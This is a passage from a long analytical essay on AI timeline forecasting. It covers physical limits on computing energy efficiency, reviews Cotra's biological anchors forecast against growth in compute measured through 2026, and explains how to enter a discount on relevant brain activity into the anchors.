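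That concession matters because the laws of thermodynamics will still hold in fifty years, whereas a limit that depends on what engineers can currently build may not. Some physicists share Cannell's doubts about the alternatives. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) reports that specialists in the physics of computation mostly regard reversible computing as a non-starter. But the brain is probably far from the thermodynamic limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel says the brain's computation is very unlikely to be anywhere near Landauer's limit, and Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron's computing uses about 10⁸ times the ideal amount of energy.

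The wiring figure is doubtful even for conventional machines. One critic couldn't find the formula in the sources Cannell cited and said that the real loss comes from charging and discharging the wire. Cannell replied that his tiles give the same capacitance per metre as an ordinary wire, about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads, and that this could hardly be a coincidence. The two methods agree at 1 volt but differ at other voltages, because the energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage, while Cannell's figure rises in direct proportion. At 0.1 volts, the standard formula gives about an eighth of his minimum.

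Existing equipment already uses less energy than Cannell's figure for a reliable wire, 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre. Another reader noted that a 100-metre copper network cable carries 10 gigabits a second in each direction and uses 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre, at most a twentieth of Cannell's figure. Merkle's figure for nerve fibres, which Cannell cites in support, is also 5 × 10⁻²¹. A thick cable couldn't replace the wires inside a chip, so 10⁻¹⁹ may describe today's chips well, but it isn't a lower limit.

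Cannell's figure of ten bits a second is also generous. He assumes elsewhere that neurons fire about once every two seconds, so each spike would have to carry 20 bits, twice Christiano's estimate. The heat calculation has a similar weakness, because blood cools the brain far faster than radiation would. Cannell reasonably answers that a coolant can remove only so much heat through a given surface, but that limit doesn't determine a specific temperature.

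### Whether energy efficiency matters commercially

Several of Cannell's readers accepted his physics for the sake of argument and asked why it mattered for forecasting. Birds fly further per calorie than aircraft, but airlines can buy fuel, and passengers pay for speed. One reader estimated that electricity made up less than a tenth of the cost of computation, so developers could buy more of it.

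At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a machine that needed a thousand times the brain's power would use $2 of electricity an hour, and one that needed a billion times as much would use $2 million. Cannell and his main opponent on this point agreed that a gap of 10⁹ would rule a system out and that a gap of 10² or 10³ wouldn't. For work worth $30 an hour, the electricity alone would cost as much as the work is worth at about 15,000 times the brain's power.

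One of Cannell's two further answers was that energy becomes the binding constraint later, when chips get cheaper but can't get more energy-efficient. Developers who want more computation will then have to pay for more power, and a design that stores and processes data in the same place, as synapses do, will beat one that separates the two.

His other answer concerned memory. He estimated that a 2021 graphics chip could perform as many operations per second as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed for a brain-sized network. It would take about 1,000 chips to hold one such network. They could run 1,000 copies of it at human speed, using about 1 kilowatt per copy, but they couldn't run one copy 1,000 times faster, because every step requires reading the whole network from memory. This is a good point about speed if the network needs one stored number per synapse. Byrnes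 estimated that it needs only 12.5 gigabytes, in which case the memory limit would no longer apply.

However, Cannell's own power estimate undercuts his main conclusion that little improvement would remain once AI matched human ability. He expected the first human-level systems to use about a kilowatt, or about 100 times as much power as a brain, so the energy efficiency of their hardware could still improve a hundredfold. His conclusion is true only of machines that have already matched the brain's energy efficiency.

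### How much chips can still gain

The most careful estimate of the limit for present chip technology comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*. (CMOS is the transistor technology used in nearly all processors.) They add two costs for each FLOP:

- the energy per transistor switch, multiplied by the number of switches
- the energy to charge the wires, which is the capacitance per metre × the average length × the number of wires × the voltage squared

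Nobody knows the best achievable values, so the estimate uses a wide range for each, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per FLOP and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and samples combinations at random. The middle result is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule for 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip reaches 1.4 × 10¹² at its peak, so the remaining room for improvement is a factor of about 200, with a range from 50 to 1,000. This supports Cannell's view that conventional chips can improve by about two more orders of magnitude, or slightly more.

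According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the best AI chips double in efficiency every two years. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years. A millionfold gain would take about 41 years, twice as long as Cannell supposed.

Newer chips leave less room for improvement. For the B200, the remaining factor is about 70 at its advertised 16-bit peak, although that peak counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. By Sharma's figures, the B200's 2026 successor, the R200, performs fewer operations per joule at its 4-bit peak, 2.5 × 10¹³ against 4 × 10¹³, because its power consumption roughly doubled. The R200's gains come mostly from memory, which it reads at 22 terabytes a second instead of 8, so the processor spends less time waiting for data.

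Measured efficiency is lower than peak efficiency. Sharma reports that El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, sustains 5.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule on 64-bit scientific work.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives two estimates of how far energy efficiency can improve. For present technology it adopts the factor of 200, so it isn't independent evidence for that figure. For any irreversible computer, it assumes that an 8-bit FLOP erases about ten bits and gets 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 10¹³ it uses for current efficiency. This second estimate is an upper bound that engineers may never approach, because it leaves out the energy needed for wires and reliable switching.

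| Efficiency | FLOP per joule | Power needed for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in real use, 2026 (Sharma) | 10¹² | 1,000 watts |
| The brain, if it performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ | 20 watts |
| Limit of present chip technology, 16-bit (Ho and colleagues) | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 3.4 watts |
| Limit of present chip technology, 4-bit (Ho and colleagues) | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 0.2 watts |
| Landauer's limit, 8-bit (Forethought) | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.00003 watts |

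The brain's row depends on the brain compute estimate, so a forecaster has to choose an estimate before judging how close the brain is to the limit. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the brain performs 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, and today's chips are already twice as efficient. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it performs 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, about as efficient as 4-bit chips are ever likely to get. A retained fraction of one half would halve the brain's figure and double the factor by which chips could surpass it.

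### Cost, copies and speed after parity

Hardware limits most directly affect how many AI systems a given power supply can run. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, one gigawatt supports a million systems of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, not counting power for cooling. At the 16-bit limit, it would support 290 million. Sharma calculates that the world's entire energy supply could sustain 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s at today's efficiency, enough for 20 billion such systems, or more than two for every living person. Energy is therefore unlikely to limit the number of systems soon, though power stations and grid connections may take years to build.

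The effect on running costs is smaller than the table suggests. If electricity is a tenth of the cost of computation, even free electricity would cut the total by only a tenth. Efficiency would matter more if chips became much cheaper, or for a robot that has to carry its own battery.

To judge how much faster a machine could run, a forecaster has to consider both power and memory. Running one 10¹⁵ FLOP/s system a thousand times faster would take a megawatt at today's efficiency and about 3.4 kilowatts at the 16-bit limit. The chips would also have to read the network from memory a thousand times as often.

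Better software could matter more than any of this. Forethought estimates that it could raise effective compute, meaning computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, by about 12 orders of magnitude. The estimate is very rough. Five of the twelve come from comparing a human lifetime's 10²⁴ FLOP with an assumed 10²⁹ for training GPT-6. Using the figure for recent frontier runs, around 10²⁶, would reduce the five to two. The total would then be about nine, still well above what chips can gain in their present form, so a hardware limit near the brain's efficiency wouldn't by itself prevent rapid progress after parity.

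Cannell wrote that if brains are efficient, human-level AI becomes feasible only near the end of chip improvement. That doesn't follow, because AI doesn't have to match the brain's energy use. Physical limits also allow developers to train much larger models. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year of the world's energy, used at their estimated efficiency limit for 16-bit operations, would power a training run of about 10³⁵ FLOP, a billion times larger than recent ones.

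Physical limits can shift the forecast date slightly by ruling out very high estimates of brain compute. Carlsmith's bound rules out only values above about 10²², which he already gave little weight. Cannell's bound would rule out nearly all values above 10¹⁵ and so bring the date forward, but it relies on his disputed minimum energies. Cannell believed that the chips of 2022 were already powerful enough and that the main thing missing was knowing how to build the software.

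## How the biological anchors forecast used the brain, and how it turned out

Cannell thought that by 2022 the main thing missing was the software. If training can produce that software, a forecaster can estimate how many FLOP the training would take. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with the algorithms of 2020, then projected when a developer could afford that much.

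### From brain FLOP/s to training FLOP

Cotra's central estimate of the brain's computation was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second, so a model that reads a thousand times faster than a person completes a thousand subjective seconds every second.

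The factor of ten allows for engineers designing less efficient networks than evolution did. It draws on a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, in which human technologies tended to use 10 to 1,000 times more energy than their natural counterparts. Cotra's factor is at the bottom of that range.

For four of her six anchors, she used this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the model's FLOP per subjective second.
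- H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse.
- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- K × P^α is the number of horizons' worth of data the model needs. In one worked example, Cotra used 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, based on how the data needs of existing models grew with their size.

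Networks of the time performed 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter on each pass, and Cotra expected 0.1 to 10 passes a second to be enough. She picked about 30 FLOP per parameter per second from the wide range these figures allow, which gives a model of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about the same as the number of synapses in the brain.

The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback after one word, while a model that learns to run a company might get feedback on a decision only after months. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do. People evolved that ability, and each evolutionary change took about a generation to test, which suggests a horizon of months or years. But developers might be able to use a much shorter one, because human supervisors can judge a step before its consequences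 arrive and people do long tasks by chaining short pieces of reasoning.

With a horizon of 8.8 hours, or 32,000 seconds, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra sampled the inputs from wide distributions instead of multiplying single values, and her median for this case was lower, at 3 × 10³⁴.

### The six anchors

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight | Effect of the human brain estimate |
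|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes a multiple of what a brain computes by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | Proportional |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | Rises as the power 1.8 |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | Proportional |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | Rises as the power 1.8 |
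| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% | Rises as the power 1.8 |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all animals' nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% | None |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% | None |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to grow from infancy to peak productivity, and a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. This was only about ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Cotra multiplied the 10²⁴ FLOP by 1,000 to estimate the requirement, though she calls that factor somewhat arbitrary. She raised the figure because AI models learn from far more data than people do (GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth), human artefacts compare especially badly with nature's in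 the resources needed to make them, and babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, language and objects.

The resulting 10²⁷ FLOP then rose to 10²⁸, because Cotra discounted amounts of computation that experience had made implausible. If AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP had been enough, some company would presumably have built transformative AI already, so she gave no probability to anything below 10²³ and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and hardly changed the others.

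The genome anchor is based on evolution's search through compact genomes, each of which codes for a large brain. The human genome holds about 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes, so the anchor assumes that many parameters, hundreds of thousands of times fewer than the neural-network anchors assume. Cotra doubted that researchers could design anything so compact. She found the anchor more plausible as a guess at how much of an ordinary model's training would need long horizons.

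For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²¹ animals alive at any time and 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal, a guess for a nematode worm. The calculation does not use an estimate for the human brain.

The human brain estimate therefore affects anchors with 80% of the weight. Halving it lowers the lifetime and genome anchors by a factor of two, but lowers the neural-network anchors by a factor of about 3.5, because a model that runs on fewer FLOP/s also has fewer parameters and so needs less data.

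The weights are Cotra's judgements about plausibility. Adding them up from the cheapest anchor gives 35% before the medium-horizon anchor and 65% after it, so the middle of the whole distribution falls close to that anchor's median of 3 × 10³⁴. (Epoch AI, in its widely used summary of the report, swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.)

### From FLOP to a date

The second half of the model covers algorithms, prices and spending rather than biology. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Prices would stop falling once they had fallen by a factor of a million, and each anchor had its own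 ceiling on algorithmic gains.

These assumptions gave an 8% chance that a developer could afford to train a transformative model by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Other inputs that she thought defensible gave very different results. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her conservative, central and aggressive probabilities for 2036 as 2%, 18% and 45%, and her conservative median as 2090.

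The model assumes that transformative AI will be built nearly as soon as it is affordable. Cotra thought this made her near-term probabilities too high, since regulation or other obstacles could get in the way. She thought it also made her long-term probabilities too low, since researchers would have time to find methods other than scaling up the neural networks of 2020.

### The forecast's record

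Cotra soon shortened her forecast. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that her median was 2040 by August 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that set the training requirement the same way but let AI systems speed up AI research before they could do all of it. His median was 2043.

The forecast's largest error was in its growth rates. In March 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the forecast using John Crox's 2025 comparison of Davidson's inputs with data from Epoch AI. Effective compute had grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, while Cotra and Davidson had assumed 3.6.

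| Growth per year | Assumed by Cotra | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in the largest training runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3, and 3.6 appears twice by coincidence.) On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall.

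Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source, a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold over seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because researchers could not yet aim directly at transformative AI, as they could at an image benchmark. But even the unadjusted rate is only a 1.7-fold improvement a year. Alexander argues that the rate was low because matching AlexNet was an easy task with few gains left to find, while work at the frontier had many.

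A calculation with a single anchor shows how much the forecast date depends on growth rates. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. The medium-horizon anchor needs 3 × 10³⁴, a gap of 11.5 orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6 times a year closes 2.8 orders of magnitude by 2025. Cotra expected spending to rise more slowly after that, and her later rates combine to growth of about 2.5 times a year, which closes the rest of the gap in 2047. Her ceilings on spending and efficiency would push this a few years later, to roughly her published median. With growth of 10.7 times a year from the start, the gap closes in 2031.

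That is close to 2030, the year Davidson's model gave when Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into it. The agreement is encouraging for the method, but it is not yet a successful prediction, because Crox used growth rates that nobody knew in 2020 and the result has only matched what forecasters in early 2026 already believed.

The model's range of dates was also too narrow. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out in 2022 that Cotra entered halving times as single numbers when they should have been distributions. Her model allowed for 18 orders of magnitude of uncertainty in the training requirement but almost none in how fast developers would cover that range. It gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as 2030.

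### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky objected to the method as well as its inputs. He holds that the computation an AI needs depends on what researchers know, so it could be many orders of magnitude above or below any biological figure. Averaging several such figures doesn't help if none of them is related to the computation needed.

*Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 essay on the dispute, includes a challenge from Yudkowsky, who asked whether anyone could play professional-level Go with the technology of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program of about a decade later. A halving time of two and a half to three and a third years implies that this would work, since the computation needed would halve three or four times in ten years. It almost certainly wouldn't have worked, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to publish ways of training networks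 with many layers. At the measured rate of 3.0 times a year, the multiple would be about 59,000, which is less implausible. Yudkowsky had challenged the weakest input in Cotra's model several years before Crox's comparison exposed it.

Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's date was too late even on her own terms. If enlarging the networks of 2020 would not produce transformative AI until the 2050s, he thought the many people looking for a better method would probably find one before then.

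Part of this misses what Cotra claimed. She asked when one route would become affordable, and she didn't say developers would take it. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with her at Open Philanthropy, defended the report on these grounds in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He also agreed with most of the weaknesses critics had listed. If brute-force training works by some date, transformative AI should arrive by then or sooner. Read that way, 2050 was a soft upper limit that an earlier arrival wouldn't contradict. But Cotra also offered 2050 as her own median, and people planned around it as a best guess.

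### Alexander's defence and a reply

Alexander concedes that the forecast was about twenty years too late and that Yudkowsky's reasoning about dates was "basically on the mark". He still defends the model's structure, arguing that AI did improve mainly through more computation, that researchers could express better algorithms as a multiple of computation, and that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared by March 2026. He also thinks the extreme anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast.

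A reply on the forum LessWrong disputes two of these points. It argues that reasoning models are the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. It adds that progress sped up even though training computation grew more slowly. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 took about a hundred times as much as its predecessor, while GPT-5 took perhaps ten times as much as GPT-4 at most. One commenter answered that the long reasoning produced by reasoning models soon costs more than hiring a person, so these models gave a one-off gain and did not change the long-run trend.

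Measurements support the reply, at least on timing. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Whether or not this counts as a "paradigm shift", it means that training computation alone became a worse guide to ability, and training computation was the quantity Cotra was predicting.

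The reply also objects to the averaging. Rough estimates work when each input is off by a factor of two or so, because independent errors partly cancel, but not when an input has nothing to do with the question. The reply treats the nematodes as a sign that Cotra's procedure had let in such inputs. Two irrelevant anchors aren't justified just because they happen to pull the forecast in opposite directions.

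This is the stronger complaint, and correcting the date to 2030 doesn't resolve it. If effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, an estimate of the required compute that is a hundred times too high or too low moves the date by about two years. Somebody who had guessed 10³⁴ FLOP without thinking about brains would have done just as well. The record since 2020 is therefore quite a severe test of the growth assumptions in Cotra's model, but it hardly tests the use of the brain to estimate the compute required.

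Cruder forecasts based on the brain have also come closer. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that in about 2000 both Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s. Neither allowed for anything like 10³⁴ FLOP of training. If human-level AI arrives in the next few years, they will have been nearly right, possibly because they left out the step where Cotra overestimated.

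### Forecasts in late 2026

In a December 2026 post, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported the post in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure also covers the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread in which a commenter points out that the largest models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

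An increase from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to 10²⁶ in 2026 is growth of 3.2 times a year, and many of the Claude models used considerably less than 10²⁶. For these models at least, physical computation grew a little more slowly than the 3.6 times a year in Epoch AI's data, so better methods must have supplied more of the progress.

The pace of progress also changed. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), and that faster growth in training computation did not explain this, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of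 this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predicted dates within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By their definition, this happens when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace its AI researchers with the best human team in the world. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

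This forecast does not use the brain. The group's August model, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, still uses effective compute, as Cotra's did. But it estimates the amount required by extrapolating from the length of tasks AI can complete, or from how much AI speeds up programmers. The November update adds several simpler extrapolations, most of which give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since several rely on data from the same company.

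Forecasts made this way have been unstable too. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by as much as 1.7 times in November, the speedup the group now infers from METR's report. The group's dates are also at the early end of current opinion, which Alexander described in March as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

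### What this implies for each anchor

Cotra stated her requirements in FLOP at 2020 efficiency, so today's training runs have to be converted to the same unit before they can be compared. If algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year for six years, one FLOP now achieves as much as about 730 did in 2020, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 7 × 10²⁸. The last column is calculated on the assumption that effective compute keeps growing by a factor of 10.7 each year.

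| Anchor | Median requirement | Compared with a 10²⁶ FLOP run in late 2026 | When such runs would reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 7 times less | Already passed |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 140 times more | 2029 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 40,000 times more | 2031 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 400,000 times more | 2032 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 1.4 billion times more | about 2036 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 1.4 trillion times more | about 2039 |

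The later dates are simple extrapolations and aren't reliable, since spending can't multiply every year for another decade. Slower growth would put the dates in the table further apart again.

**Lifetime.** Developers passed the unadjusted 10²⁴ FLOP years ago, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundred times larger, even before counting better algorithms. They have also passed Cotra's median of 10²⁸. The unadjusted figure was too low, because AI has not yet had an effect comparable to the industrial revolution's, an effect she associated with economic growth of around 30% a year. Her adjusted anchor has not been ruled out, because its distribution has a long tail above the median.

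Alexander considers the short-horizon anchor refuted because AI already handles tasks that take people seconds and has not become transformative. But he treats the horizon as the length of task a model can do, whereas in Cotra's formula it is the amount of experience behind each piece of feedback in training. Today's models learned mostly by predicting the next token, and they can now finish software jobs that take a person a day. The short-horizon anchor depends on this kind of transfer from short training signals to long tasks. The models were also later trained on longer problems, so the success isn't due to short horizons alone. Even so, the 20% that Cotra gave this anchor now looks too low.

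If the AI Futures Project is right and AI outperforms top experts by the end of 2027, the training run that produces it will use about 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute. That is a thirteenth of the short-horizon median and almost 40,000 times less than the medium-horizon median. Cotra would then have overestimated the compute required and underestimated its growth, and any accuracy in the corrected date of 2030 would be partly luck.

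**Genome.** Current models have far more parameters than the genome has bytes, so developers have not found the compact design that this anchor, taken literally, describes. Cotra's other argument against the anchor has weakened. She noted that no model could learn a complex new skill, such as an unfamiliar video game, from a few hours' experience, although the anchor implied that this should already take little computation.

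**Medium horizon.** One of Cotra's side calculations partly tests the formula behind this anchor. She estimated that training a model to learn a new video game as fast as a person, with a horizon of one hour, would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (The printed calculation uses 10¹¹ parameters, but the result matches the 3 × 10⁹ she assumes in the text.) Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about the time a ten-year-old needs, and most Claude models of that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Her estimate was therefore about the right size, even if Fable itself used more. This is weak support for the formula, because the model had probably read guides to the game and nobody trained it the way Cotra imagined.

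Transformative AI before the mid-2030s would count heavily against the long-horizon anchor. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of the world's energy could power at most about 10³⁵ FLOP with present chip technology, so reaching the equivalent of 10³⁸ FLOP would require algorithms a thousand times more efficient than those of 2020. At the measured rate of improvement, algorithms are already nearly that efficient.

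**Evolution.** Nothing since 2020 has tested this anchor directly, although the early arrival of transformative AI would make it irrelevant. The anchor doesn't use an estimate of the human brain's computation, so claims about which brain activity matters for intelligence don't affect it.

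## How to enter a disputed discount into a forecast

Cotra's other anchors use an estimate of the human brain's computation, so they give lower training requirements if much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with intelligence. Accepting that 90% of the counted activity is irrelevant brings the forecast date forward by only about one to three years, depending on the anchor and on how fast effective compute grows. The calculation takes five steps, and the first two sometimes show that the claim doesn't affect the estimate.

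### Name the quantity

A claim that part of the brain is irrelevant can be about energy, operations, parameters or training data, and each of these enters a forecast in a different place.

| Claim | Quantity | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Cells use energy to make proteins | Joules | Only estimates that start from the brain's power supply |
| Some spikes only protect the cell | Operations | F, the model's FLOP per subjective second |
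| Desk work doesn't need the cerebellum | Operations and parameters | F and P, the number of parameters |
| Many synapses hold copies of the same fact | Parameters | P |
| People learn nothing while asleep | Training time | The 10⁹ seconds in the lifetime anchor |

The claim that "most of the brain's activity is maintenance" could belong in several of these rows, so a forecaster has to find out what the scientists measured. If they measured oxygen or glucose, the claim is about joules, and the forecaster needs a further argument to turn it into a claim about operations.

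### Check that the estimate counted it

The mechanistic method assigns no FLOP to housekeeping, so the retained fraction f is 1 for a claim about housekeeping, however much energy housekeeping uses.

The limit method, by contrast, converts all of the brain's 20 watts into bit erasures. If the whole brain divided its energy as Jamadar and colleagues think human grey matter does, removing the energy used for resting potentials and housekeeping would lower the bound from 7 × 10²¹ to about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. With Lennie's budget, it would fall to about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Both deductions are legitimate, but they hardly matter to a forecaster whose central estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

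Some energy-based estimates have already made the deduction. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, estimated an upper limit for the evolution anchor from the total energy the Earth has received from the Sun. An earlier version of this calculation had converted the energy into FLOP at Landauer's limit. They used the brain's own rate instead, which gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and then the whole body's, which gave 2 × 10⁴⁰. (Cotra's figure was 10⁴¹.)

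A brain's FLOP per joule is its computation divided by all the energy it uses, so upkeep already lowers the rate. Subtracting upkeep from the energy total as well would count it twice. A discount on operations still applies, because it lowers the brain's useful FLOP per joule. This version of the evolution anchor therefore scales with f, unlike Cotra's.

### Give the retained fraction a distribution

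Nobody knows f well enough to enter it as a single number. The probabilities below are only illustrative, and they assume a forecaster who is using the mechanistic estimate to forecast AI that does desk work.

| f | What would have to be true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI needs the equivalent of everything the estimate counted | 30% |
| 0.5 | It can do without the cerebellum, or without a similar share of operations | 50% |
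| 0.2 | It can also do without most baseline activity | 15% |
| 0.05 | Only the extra activity during a task matters | 5% |

The last row is generous, since the usual argument for it mistakes a marginal cost for a share of the total.

Dates depend on the logarithm of f, so the forecaster should average the logarithms. Here the average of log₁₀ f is −0.32, or an f of 0.48. Averaging f directly would give 0.58 and slightly understate the effect. The 5% chance of an extreme discount contributes a fifth of the −0.32, so it deserves some but not most of the forecaster's attention.

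The forecaster can then compare the uncertainty about the discount with the uncertainty about the brain. Suppose Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s covers two standard deviations on either side of the middle, although he doesn't present it that way. One standard deviation is then a factor of ten, or 1.0 on the logarithmic scale, while the illustrative distribution for f has a standard deviation of 0.32. If the two are independent, their variances add, and the combined standard deviation is 1.05, only 5% more than for the brain alone.

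Astral Codex Ten suggests that this kind of check could have helped Cotra. If she had entered growth rates as distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis could have identified algorithmic progress as one of the most important inputs. It would have ranked f much lower.

### Carry it through each anchor

The requirements of the lifetime and genome anchors are proportional to f. The neural-network anchors are more sensitive to f, because P is a fixed ratio of F and the data needed grows as P^0.8. Multiplying F by f therefore multiplies the requirement by f × f^0.8, or f^1.8. Cotra rounds this up, saying that a tenfold change in the model's FLOP per second changes training FLOP by a factor of about 100.

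Later research suggests that her rounded figure is closer to the truth. In March 2022 the forum writer nostalgebraist shared DeepMind's "Chinchilla" paper in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Jacob Hilton commented that the paper's results imply data should grow in direct proportion to parameters, which makes the exponent 2. For example, he said, if a transformative model were 100,000 times larger than the models of the day, it would need ten times more training computation than Cotra had estimated.

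The exponent could differ for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports that the computation for reinforcement learning also follows a power law in model size, with a similar exponent, and that the data a model needs doesn't simply rise in proportion to the horizon. The second finding affects the requirement, but not the ratio between the discounted and undiscounted requirements if the horizon stays the same.

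The table applies three values of f to Cotra's medians, using the exponent of 1.8 from her report.

| Anchor | No discount (FLOP) | f = 0.5 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2.9 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10²⁹ | 4.6 × 10²⁸ |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 1.5 × 10³³ | 3 × 10³² | 1.5 × 10³² |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 8.6 × 10³³ | 4.8 × 10³² | 1.4 × 10³² |
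| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2.9 × 10³⁷ | 1.6 × 10³⁶ | 4.6 × 10³⁵ |
| Evolution (Cotra's version) | 10⁴¹ | 10⁴¹ | 10⁴¹ | 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime row slightly overstates the discount's effect. Cotra's 10²⁸ includes a correction for low amounts of computation that experience had made implausible. Discounting the starting point moves more of the distribution into that range, so the corrected median falls by less than the discount.

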